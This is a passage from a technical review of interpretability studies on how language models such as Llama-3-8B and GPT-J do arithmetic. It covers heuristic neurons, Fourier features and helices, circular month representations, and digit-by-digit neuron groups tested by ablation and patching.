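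Stolfo and colleagues had found the same division of labour by patching. Baeumel and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2 XL, which can't do the sums. Two models are too few to tell whether the division of labour makes a model good at arithmetic or is just something larger and better-trained models have.

The logit lens decodes the middle layers of a model as if they encoded tokens in the same way as the final layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, and that its output is hard to interpret even when it seems to work, because the encoding changes between layers. This may partly explain why the answer appears so late in GPT-NeoX-20B, whereas in Llama-3-8B a classifier trained separately at each layer could read it from halfway through. It also affects the distinction between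 direct and indirect heuristics, because the layer-16 neuron might promote something meaningful in a form that the logit lens can't decode.

### Five kinds of rule

Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of heuristic after looking through many grids. Each type has adjustable parameters, and the first three can apply to either operand or to the result.

| Type | Condition | A neuron in Llama-3-8B |
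|---|---|---|
| Range | Value lies in an interval | Subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | Value leaves a given remainder | Products divisible by 13 |
| Pattern | Digits fit a three-place template | Sums with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are equal | Subtractions of a number from itself |
| Multi-result | Result is one of two to four values (division only) | Quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

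An algorithm then compared every important neuron with every rule. For example, one rule for subtraction is "the result lies between 150 and 180". With operands from 0 to 300 and no negative answers, there are 45,451 prompts, and 4,216 of them satisfy this rule. The algorithm takes the 4,216 prompts on which the neuron is most active and checks how many satisfy the rule. If at least 60% do, the neuron counts as an example of the rule. When testing for a direct heuristic, the algorithm first multiplies the activation on each prompt by the score that the neuron's vector gives to the right answer. This ranks the prompts by how much the neuron helps produce the right answer, which may differ from how active it is.

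By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator matched at least one rule. A match is weaker evidence for a broad rule than for a narrow one, because a neuron that ranked the prompts at random would score, on average, the share of all prompts that satisfy the rule. In subtraction, a score of 60% is strong evidence for the rule "the result is between 150 and 180", which 9% of prompts satisfy, but weak evidence for "the second number is at most 100", which 56% satisfy. About three quarters of multiplication prompts have an even result, and 99.7% of division prompts have a result between 0 and 100.

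Taken literally, the published procedure would match every division neuron to that last rule. Nikankin and colleagues list a neuron under it, but they also show a division neuron that matched no rule, so their code presumably applies another condition that they don't describe. They set the 60% threshold by estimating by hand how many matches were false or missed, and they report no comparison with shuffled activations. Each neuron also had many chances to match, since the modulo type alone allows up to 249 rules for an operator. The share of neurons with a real pattern could therefore be well below 91%.

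The labels are approximate too. One subtraction neuron in layer 29 is labelled "result divisible by 8", but the ten numbers its vector promotes most, including 192, 384 and 336, are all multiples of 16. The final rule list has no rule for divisibility by 16. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they could only define rules that people recognise, so some of the 9% of neurons without a label may follow rules that no one has thought of.

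### How overlapping rules reach 158

Rules as broad as "between 150 and 180" can together produce an exact answer. Suppose four neurons respond to "226 - 68 =", each boosting the answers that fit its rule by the same amount. One promotes answers in that range, another promotes even answers, a third promotes answers with 5 as the tens digit, and the fourth promotes answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The last three neurons and the equal boosts are invented for illustration.

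| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Tens digit 5 | Remainder 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each rule fits many numbers, but 158 is the only number below 1,000 that fits all four. The closest alternatives receive just one fewer boost, so the model could get the answer wrong if a single neuron fails to respond or responds weakly. With many more rules, one neuron's failure is less likely to change the answer. The frequencies in the modular addition networks single out an answer in much the same way.

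The prompt also satisfies "the first number is even", which Nikankin and colleagues give as an example of a rule associated with this prompt. The rule concerns only one operand, so a neuron following it would probably be an indirect heuristic and would not promote 158 itself. Instead, it and another neuron that detects an even second number might together help activate a later neuron that promotes even answers. Nikankin and colleagues assume that indirect heuristics work roughly this way, but they did not trace which later neurons use which earlier ones.

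### Removing the rules

If the labels are right, removing the neurons for a rule should mainly reduce accuracy on sums that satisfy that rule. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by setting all the neurons with a given label to zero and measuring accuracy on 100 prompts that satisfy the rule and 100 that do not. On the prompts that satisfy it, accuracy fell from 95% to 66% on average. For most rules, accuracy fell less on the other prompts.

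The model still got two thirds of the sums right without the neurons for one of the rules each sum satisfies. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. First, some neurons don't respond to every prompt that satisfies their rule, so the model wasn't using them for the prompts they missed. Second, each prompt satisfies several rules, so other neurons still push the model towards the right answer.

In a second experiment, they identified the rules that a particular sum satisfies and removed the neurons that best matched those rules, up to a set number. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons chosen at random from those matching rules the sum does not satisfy. Accuracy fell much further when they removed the neurons for rules the sum satisfies, in both Llama models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

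The gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because one would expect some gap under almost any mechanism. Neurons that match a sum's rules are likely to be active on that sum, while neurons that match other rules are more likely to be inactive, and setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing. The result still shows that the labels are useful, because one can use them to predict fairly well which neurons the model needs for an untested sum, given only the two operands and the answer.

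### Where the rules fail, and when they appear

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons matched the sums it got wrong, so the errors don't seem to come from too few rules applying. However, the heuristic neurons together raised the logit of the correct answer slightly more for the sums it got right.

They conclude that the model fails mainly because its neurons promote the right answer too weakly, either because they don't respond when they should or because their vectors give it too low a score. The evidence for this is thin, since the difference was slight and the samples were small. An error also depends on how strongly the neurons promote the wrong answer the model gives, which this comparison didn't measure.

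Nikankin and colleagues studied how the mechanism developed in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published checkpoints saved during training. They examined checkpoints from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final one at step 143,000. Neurons gradually acquired the heuristics they have in the finished model. At each checkpoint, the neurons that already had their final heuristic accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. Removing 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics matched a sum brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. They infer that the heuristics were the main mechanism from early on and did not replace an earlier one.

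This history comes from a model that gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right over the range tested. It explains only how the model learned to solve the sums it gets right, which may not be typical. The number range is partly to blame for the low accuracy, since Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that the same model gets 77.2% of additions right when both numbers are below 100. No one has followed the rules through the training of a model as good at arithmetic as Llama-3-8B. Gradual growth does have some independent support. Deng et al. argue in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* that language models first learn shortcuts that use few of the input tokens, then add more complex patterns as training goes on.

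### What the neurons say about entanglement

A neuron often has several labels, but in many of the published examples they describe one pattern in different ways, so multiple labels alone don't show that a neuron is polysemantic. The layer-31 neuron for sums in the 250s has three labels: results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with 5 as the tens digit. A multiplication neuron in layer 30 has the labels "first number divisible by 13", "second number divisible by 13" and "result divisible by 13". Because 13 is prime, a product is divisible by 13 exactly when at least one of its factors is, so the third label covers the first two.

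A neuron in layer 17 is a better candidate for polysemanticity. It responds to first numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and also to second numbers that do. These could count as two features, one for each operand, or as a single feature, "one of the numbers ends in 2 or 7". The ablation test for polysemanticity would require removing this neuron alone, but Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons only in groups.

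The study gives much stronger evidence that the answer is distributed. Thousands of neurons contribute to each operator, and removing all the neurons for one rule leaves most answers intact.

The large overlap between operators also gives some support to the claim that components serve several tasks. A neuron that promotes the numbers from 150 to 180 could plausibly help with both addition and subtraction, since its vector is the same in each case. But Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to rules separately for each operator, and don't report whether a shared neuron keeps the same rule. They also did not record what these neurons do on ordinary text, although *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* found that some important neurons are also used for sums in code and word problems.

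The knockout experiments don't test the strongest claim, that the sub-tasks of a sum can't change separately. They measured how often the model was still right, but not which wrong answers it gave. Recording the wrong answers would be a fairly easy extension. If removing the neurons for "tens digit 5" changed 158 to 148 or 168, for example, the tens would have gone wrong separately from the other digits.

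Nikankin and colleagues did not test for superposition. They chose the neuron as their unit of analysis and did not look for features in other directions, so they could not compare the number of features with the number of dimensions.

### Rules of thumb or pieces of an algorithm

A neuron that responds to subtraction results between 150 and 180 needs input that depends on the difference between the two operands. In the Llama models, each neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. If the stream encodes the size of each operand linearly, one reading could rise with the difference while the other falls, and their product could peak in a middle range. A single neuron would then perform a rough subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues did not test this or any other explanation of how neurons come to respond to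 particular ranges.

Readable neurons don't rule out an overall algorithm either. In the modular addition network, a neuron that seems to follow a rule about multiples of 8 is part of a trigonometric calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a similar calculation for addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Nikankin and colleagues consider earlier findings of such Fourier features incomplete, because many other kinds of rule contribute across the four operators. A small exploratory analysis in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that heuristic neurons may belong to circuits for separate digits. A neuron that responds to even results would fit any of these accounts, so deciding between them requires experiments on larger parts of the model.

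## Number representations built from sines and cosines in pretrained models

Neurons that seem to follow a jumble of rules may together be doing an orderly calculation visible only in other coordinates, as in the networks trained on modular addition. Several studies claim that pretrained language models also represent numbers as angles. If the models also calculate with these angles, a neuron that fires for 6, 16 and 26 may be a simple part of one procedure.

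A Fourier feature represents a number by the sine and cosine of an angle proportional to it. Its period is how much the number must increase before these values repeat. In pretrained models the most prominent periods include 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal notation. The feature with period 10 gives a whole number's last digit, and the one with period 2 gives its parity.

### Rough size and remainders

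Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) made an early version of the claim in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model, on sums of two numbers up to 260, in phrasings such as "Put together 15 and 93". The fine-tuned model got 99.7% of unseen sums right.

The logit lens showed that layers contributed to the answer, 108, in two ways. Some raised the logits of all numbers close to 108. Others raised the logits of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. For example, MLP layer 33 promoted even numbers.

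Zhou and colleagues then broke the logits into waves. A wave with period 520 has one broad peak over the whole range of answers, so it can raise the logits of numbers near 108 but barely separates 108 from 107. A wave with period 2 separates 107 from 108 completely but has the same value at 108 and 208. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. In this example, the five largest waves in the final logits were enough to pick out 108.

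To test whether the model needs these waves, they filtered out the low frequencies (periods above about 10) or the high frequencies (the rest) from the outputs of its layers. This is the accuracy that remained:

| Removed (accuracy, %) | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| High frequencies | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

The errors fit the two roles. Without the low frequencies from the MLP layers, the model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still gave the right last digit. Without the high frequencies from the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6. The patching test for a modular mechanism would give stronger evidence, but each removal disrupted one sub-task and left the other largely intact.

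Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly work out remainders. The table supports the claim about MLP layers better than the claim about attention layers. Removing the high frequencies from both kinds of layer does far more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the MLP layers must supply remainders too. A late attention layer may also just pass on a remainder that an earlier MLP layer computed.

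The representation seems to come from pretraining on text. GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on the sums reached 94.4% accuracy but showed none of the short waves, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 54% from scratch, but it reached 100% in all five runs when its number embeddings were taken from a pretrained model and held fixed.

But these models had all trained on the sums they were tested on, and a model that learned arithmetic from ordinary text might work differently. Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 without fine-tuning, giving them four worked examples in the prompt. They found similar waves, and most errors were multiples of 10 (93% for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2). Kantamneni and Tegmark describe these results as preliminary, and their own study is the main attempt to settle the question.

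### A helix for every number

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J got 80.5%, and Pythia-6.9B got slightly fewer than GPT-J. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-J, whose MLP layers have a simpler design.

Kantamneni and Tegmark first recorded GPT-J's residual stream after the first block for each number from 0 to 360. Broken into waves, the vectors had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Up to 99, the direction in which they varied most also grew almost linearly with the number. This suggested a formula with a straight part and a periodic part:

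$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^\top$$

Here $h_a$ is the vector at the position of the number a, and C is a matrix of fitted constants. With one period, the points form a helix, circling as they move along a line. The full version has four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100) that share one line. The choice of 100 rested partly on the assumption that a decimal period was likely. The peak at period 2 disappeared when the analysis covered 361 numbers instead of 360, but later tests showed that the period-2 wave affects the answer.

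The numbers 68 and 78 are at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. They differ only on the line and on the circle with period 100. We would therefore expect errors of exactly 10, and these are the most common. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, that number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%.

To fit C, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the vectors at each layer to the 100 directions in which they vary most, then used linear regression. They tested the fit by patching. They gave the model a sum with a different first number, a′ + b, and replaced the vector at that number's position with the helix's prediction for a. If the helix captures the information the model uses, the logit of a + b should rise as much as it does with the model's actual vector for a. The table shows the average rise over 100 pairs of prompts, at the best layer for each method.

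| Replacement vector in GPT-J | Rise in logit of a + b |
|---|---|
| The real vector for a | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine directions of greatest variation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect with nine terms, one of which contributes nothing because the sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number. It also worked for numbers left out of the fit and failed when the numbers were shuffled before fitting, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

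The helix explains less on other tasks. It did well on subtracting 23 (7.05 out of 7.45), but it did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65), dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder (4.55 against 5.24), and solving x − a = 0 (4.56 against 4.77). GPT-J's number vectors evidently contain something else that the model uses for these three tasks.

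### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by combining the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, and they assign each step to particular attention heads and MLP layers. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads account for 84% of the effect of all heads. Eleven of these, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Of the other nine heads, five in late layers also pass the helix for the sum to the logits, and four have mixed roles.

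The MLP layers fall into two groups, based on measurements of how closely each layer's output resembles a helix for a + b and how that output affects the answer. Across layers 14 to 18, the outputs increasingly resemble the helix and affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 onwards, the resemblance weakens and more of the effect goes directly to the logits.

About 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) are enough to get 80% of the prompts right when the rest are held at their average values. In the most demanding test, Kantamneni and Tegmark took each of these neurons and fitted the input to its nonlinear function with a formula made of linear, sine and cosine terms in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with the formulas' values preserved about 75% of the performance. The same kind of replacement had left accuracy unchanged in the modular addition network, so the account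 of GPT-J is much less exact.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call GPT-J's method the clock, after the algorithm in those small networks, but they could not isolate its central step, which combines the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b. The helix for a + b at the last position shows that GPT-J represents the answer in the same format as the operands, but the pizza algorithm or a large collection of rules could also produce it. The helix for the sum fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think that this model probably uses a modified algorithm.

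"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" gives a plausible explanation for why a model would use circles. A straight line fits GPT-J's number vectors very well ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding numbers by their positions along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, where GPT-J gets over 80%. With 100 points on one line, a small error gives a neighbouring number instead of the right one. A circle with period 10 has only ten points, so the same error is less likely to change the answer.

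### Why a circle is one feature and not two

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) argues that some features need two or more dimensions, whereas researchers had often assumed that each feature has a single direction. The paper calls a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split them into two groups that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first kind, and dog breeds, which exclude one another, are an example of the second. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

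The circle for last digits is irreducible. If the ten digits are spaced evenly round a circle of radius 1, starting with 0 on the right, 3 and 7 both land at −0.31 on the horizontal axis, so this coordinate alone can't distinguish them. Tilting the axis can give each digit its own position, but the closest two are then at most about 0.13 apart, compared with 0.62 for neighbours on the circle. The two coordinates are not independent, because the first leaves at most two possible values for the second. They are not mutually exclusive either, because both are non-zero for most digits.

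Real data never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how close a feature comes to being splittable. They looked for candidate features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a model's internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They grouped entries that point in similar directions and found circles for days of the week and months in both GPT-2 and the open model Mistral 7B, and a circle for years of the 20th century in GPT-2.

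Circular representations affect how one counts features. Training penalises an autoencoder for using two entries at once, so Engels and colleagues expect it to cover a circle with many entries in overlapping directions. Someone who counted each entry as a feature would find more features than dimensions and call it superposition, even though there is only one circle in a plane. Engels and colleagues therefore revise the superposition hypothesis so that its units are small, nearly perpendicular subspaces instead of single directions.

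### Adding months in base ten

From interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues concluded that these models use the circles for days and months to answer questions such as which month comes a given number of months after another. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions with ordinary addition rather than by rotating around a circle of twelve. When asked what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 into February.

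The model's mistakes suggest that it does not add months by moving around a circle, where the step from December to January is like any other. With offsets of up to 24 months, it was right every time when the answer fell in the same year and 55% of the time when it had to go past December.

The main evidence comes from swapping answers between tasks. For each task, Feucht and colleagues trained a method to find a few directions in the residual stream that carry the answer. When they copied the contents of these directions from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from "six months after August" into a sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps from months into sums gave the predicted number, with or without an extra 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month. The directions were trained separately for each task, so training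 doesn't explain why they worked across tasks.

For questions the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swaps also revealed the correct intermediate sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right answer.

These results are compatible with the circles. Feucht and colleagues also found the circle at the position of the month's name, where the model may read off the month's number. At the last position, where the model calculates, the circle for the answer appeared only around layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had combined the two numbers.

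Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18 have fixed vectors that lie largely in the directions that carry the sum. Setting these neurons, 0.2% of the layer, to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on sums of numbers from 1 to 100, and from 81% to 37% on offsets of up to twelve months. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero left accuracy on the sums at 86%. The rest of the model was intact, so these 28 neurons are not a complete adding circuit.

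The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron fires with its group's period and writes to the directions for that same period. Choosing neurons by where they write makes some overlap with the waves likely, but it doesn't guarantee that a neuron's firing pattern will match the period it writes to.

The neurons in each group represent the group's result together. For "four hours after 18:00", the answer is 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Each of the six neurons with period 5 contributes a vector in the plane for that period, and these add up to a vector that points roughly at the angle for 2. Different periods use separate neurons and perpendicular directions.

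These neurons may also supply the step that was missing in GPT-J. A Llama neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons mainly take one reading from the starting time and the other from the offset. In one neuron, the first reading responds to hours divisible by 5 and the second to offsets that leave a remainder of 1. The trigonometric method requires this kind of product, between a wave in one number and a wave in the other. On plain sums, though, both readings respond to both numbers in all 28 neurons, so this explanation may not apply there.

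Finally, Feucht and colleagues located the waves using sums alone, then steered the model by setting them to a chosen value while it answered questions about months, days and hours. On average the answers moved to the chosen value, which is good evidence that the tasks share these waves. But they had to make the waves ten times larger than normal, and steering largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". They also could not work out how the model numbers the days of the week.

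### Shapes shared between concepts

The six periods take up eleven directions in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, and almost all of them are perpendicular to one another. The waves therefore look separable from each other by a change of axes, like the two rotated arrows in the opening example and unlike the three arrows squeezed into a plane. They might still overlap with features for grammar or anything else the model represents. Feucht and colleagues tried other phrasings, but only of questions about months, days and hours.

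The concepts of school arithmetic are less neatly separated than the sine and cosine waves. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined the last position in the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark, on addition and multiplication of numbers up to 99. They tracked 108 concepts, such as the carry, the units digit of the answer and whether an operand is even. For addition, about 80% of pairs of concepts shared directions more than expected by chance.

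They call this superposition, but it may not be so in the strict sense. Many of the concepts depend on the same digits, so some overlap would occur however much capacity the model had. For instance, a wave with period 2 contributes to both the parity of the sum and its last digit.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a shape found for one concept belongs to that concept or comes from related ones. They removed the directions of related concepts and checked whether the evidence for the shape grew or shrank. It grew in 19% of 1,330 cases, each a combination of model, task, layer, concept and data preparation method. They call the shape inherited in the other 81%. Shapes for the digits of the answer are almost bound to be inherited, because other concepts on the list already determine those digits, so an inherited shape doesn't show that the model fails to represent the digit. It is still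 a reason not to take a neat circle as proof of a dedicated mechanism for the units digit.

The best-supported shape was a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) in 1,208 of 1,457 cases and a torus (which combines two circles) in 230. The plain helix in this comparison had only one period, so Kumar and colleagues present the result as refining the earlier helix, not refuting it.

They also measured how much the shapes matter. Removing all the directions that carry a concept reduced accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, and removing only the directions that the shape occupies reduced it by 7.7. For Llama-3.1-8B, removing all the directions reduced accuracy by only 5.0 points, another sign that its arithmetic is harder to capture in this way.

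### Rules or waves

Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only part of the mechanism, and they point out that Zhou and colleagues studied fine-tuned models. For addition, the later studies answer the objection about fine-tuning. The自 broader objection that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism is still plausible, particularly for multiplication and division, where the helix model works less well.

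The case for the other side is that many of their rules are themselves periodic. "The result is even" is a single wave with period 2, plus a constant. "The result ends in 5" is a sum of five waves. If n is the result and m = n − 5, the expression

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\left[1 + 2\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{10} + 2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{10} + 2\cos\tfrac{6\pi m}{10} + 2\cos\tfrac{8\pi m}{10} + \cos \pi m\right]$$

equals 1 when n ends in 5 and 0 for every other whole number. But enough waves can reproduce any rule, as in the small networks, so the two readings differ only if a neuron follows one or two waves and not the full set. A single wave with period 10 treats the last digits quite differently from the rule:

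| Last digit | 5 | 4 or 6 | 3 or 7 | 2 or 8 | 1 or 9 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule "ends in 5" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single wave | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |

The matching procedure of Nikankin and colleagues can miss this difference because it checks only which prompts activate a neuron most. If a neuron follows this wave in the first number, the numbers that end in 5 all activate it most, and the neuron gets a perfect score for the rule "the first number ends in 5". A small piece of evidence for the waves is that a sharp rule also requires a wave with period 3.3, which is not among the strongest that Zhou and colleagues list for GPT-2-XL.

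Neurons that follow range rules are evidence against the wave explanation. A neuron that fires only for results from 150 to 180 can't be following a wave with period 100, because it would then respond equally to results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. Nikankin and colleagues included larger numbers, as in 226 − 68, while the helix study stopped at 99 and Feucht and colleagues at 100. This difference may explain some of the disagreement, since a broad wave and a range rule are harder to tell apart when the numbers are small.

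A direct test would fit each of a set of neurons in one model twice, once with its best rule and once with a few waves, allowing both fits the same number of adjustable constants. It would then replace the neurons with each set of fits, on sums not used in the fitting, and compare both the accuracy and the particular wrong answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only the wave fits, in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons in Llama-3-8B but did not replace them with idealised rules, and Feucht and colleagues did not substitute fitted waves for their 28 neurons.

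Feucht and colleagues set the two neurons with period 2 to zero. One of these neurons responds to odd sums and the other to even sums. Probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. One would expect this whether the neurons follow a wave or a rule about even numbers, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

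## Separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds

People who add on paper work one column at a time. A model that adds with rules of thumb or waves doesn't need to do this, but several experiments suggest that some models handle the digits of an answer at least partly separately. These experiments are the strongest evidence that a language model's arithmetic is modular. Researchers have read each digit of a number from a model's activations, and have changed one digit of an answer by editing a group of neurons, often without changing the other digits.

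### Reading digits from a single token

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) began by asking Llama-3-8B to add seven numbers with a total below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For example, when the right answer is 833, errors such as 633 or 823 are more likely than 831 or 834. In tests with four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit.

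Levy and Geva then looked for the digits inside the model with circular probes. Each probe is a fitted linear map from the residual stream to a plane where the ten digits are evenly spaced on a circle, so the angle of the resulting point gives the digit. They fitted one probe per digit position on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested the probes on the other 200. The probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama-3-8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third upwards. Probes for base 5 reached 67% and 72%, and no other base exceeded 16%. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers on one circle was right at most 1% of the time.

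The result for Llama-3-8B is more surprising because its tokens are whole numbers, whereas Mistral 7B has a separate token for each digit.

The comparison gives digits an advantage because neighbours on a circle of 2,000 numbers are 200 times closer together than neighbours on a circle of ten. The large circle's failure shows that the exact value can't be read from it, but the model could still represent a number's rough size.

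A probe can also recover the tens digit from a model that does not represent it separately. On a circle with period 100, the number 47 lies 4.7 tenths of the way round. Turning the circle back by 0.45 tenths gives 4.25, which rounds to 4, and the same rotation works for every number from 40 to 49. A probe could therefore read the tens digit from the period-100 wave in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, even though the wave's angle also depends on the units.

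To test whether Llama-3-8B uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the number to the opposite point on one circle at layer 3. On the tens circle, this should change the 7 to a 2 and produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% of cases for tens and 15% for units and hundreds, and came close in about half. A random number would be correct 0.1% of the time, so the circles do affect the answer. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also hold other, redundant representations. Waves would be one example, since adding 5 to a number should also reverse the wave with period 2, which this intervention may leave unchanged.

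### Choosing neurons by digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Tanja Baeumel and four colleagues asked whether models also calculate digit by digit. Their main experiments used Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and the open model OLMo 2 7B, all of which write a three-digit answer as one token. Each prompt contained one solved example and a question, such as "157 + 431 = 588; 347 + 231 =". All numbers and answers had three digits, and no column produced a carry. Only about a third of the three-digit sums with three-digit answers have no carry.

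The researchers wanted neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column. The sums 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units column, so a neuron that deals with units should respond to them similarly. They measured this with the Fisher score:

$$F = \frac{\sum_c N_c(\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c N_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

Here c is a pair of digits in the chosen column, such as 7 and 1. $N_c$ is the number of prompts with that pair, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on them, and $\mu$ is its mean over all prompts. The score F is the ratio of the variation that the digit pair explains to the variation it leaves unexplained. The explained share is F/(1 + F), so a score of 0.6 means the pair accounts for 37.5% of the neuron's variation. With 1,000 prompts, a neuron unrelated to the digits would score about 0.05, so the cut-offs the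 researchers tried, from 0.4 to 1.0, are well above chance.

For addition in Llama-3-8B, the best cut-offs were 0.6 for units, 0.5 for tens and 0.9 for hundreds. With these cut-offs, an average of 60.3% of the neurons in a relevant layer, or about 8,600, belonged to at least one of the three groups. This is far more than the 200 per layer of Nikankin and colleagues, partly because a neuron can have a high Fisher score without affecting the answer.

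*Modular Arithmetic* presents the small overlap between the groups as a first sign of modularity. The overlap is below 2% only for cut-offs of 0.7 and above, and the units and tens groups used in Llama-3-8B have lower cut-offs. The small overlap is also partly a result of how the score is defined. If the digits in different columns are independent, as they roughly are in these prompts, the shares of a neuron's variation that they explain cannot add up to more than 100%. A score of 0.7 means a share of 41%, and a score above 1 means a share of more than half, so no neuron can score above 1 for two columns.

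### Swapping one digit of the answer

The swap test is much better evidence. The researchers patched the units group's activations from 261 + 512 (answer 773) into 347 + 231 (answer 578), and the model answered 573, which has the units digit of 773.

Both answers in this example have 7 as the tens digit, so it would not reveal whether a swap also changed the tens. The published results avoid this problem by using 200 pairs of sums that share one number and differ in every digit of the other, as in 123 + 456 = 579 and 123 + 562 = 685. The table shows what each swap in Llama-3-8B should produce for this pair, along with the average changes in probability over all 200 pairs, in percentage points.

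| Group swapped | Original answer | Intended answer | Most common leak | Numbers not combining the two answers' digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 579: −78.9 | 575: +30.9 | 585: +10.6 | +29.8 |
| Tens | 579: −57.3 | 589: +22.8 | 689: +4.6 | +26.1 |
| Hundreds | 579: −77.0 | 679: +45.6 | 689: +5.0 | +24.8 |

In every row, the intended answer gained far more than any other combination of the two answers' digits. There was still considerable spillover into other digits, especially from units into tens. The last column, calculated from the published changes, shows that a quarter to a half of the lost probability went to numbers with at least one digit that matches neither sum. *Modular Arithmetic* does not list these numbers. Some may have the right units digit but a neighbouring tens digit, which one would expect if the model combined the new units digit with a rough estimate of the sum.

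A stricter measure is how often the intended answer became the model's actual output:

| Successful swaps (%) | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, addition | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, subtraction | 49 | 19.5 | 51 |
| Llama-3-70B, addition | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, subtraction | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64 | 53 | 54.5 |

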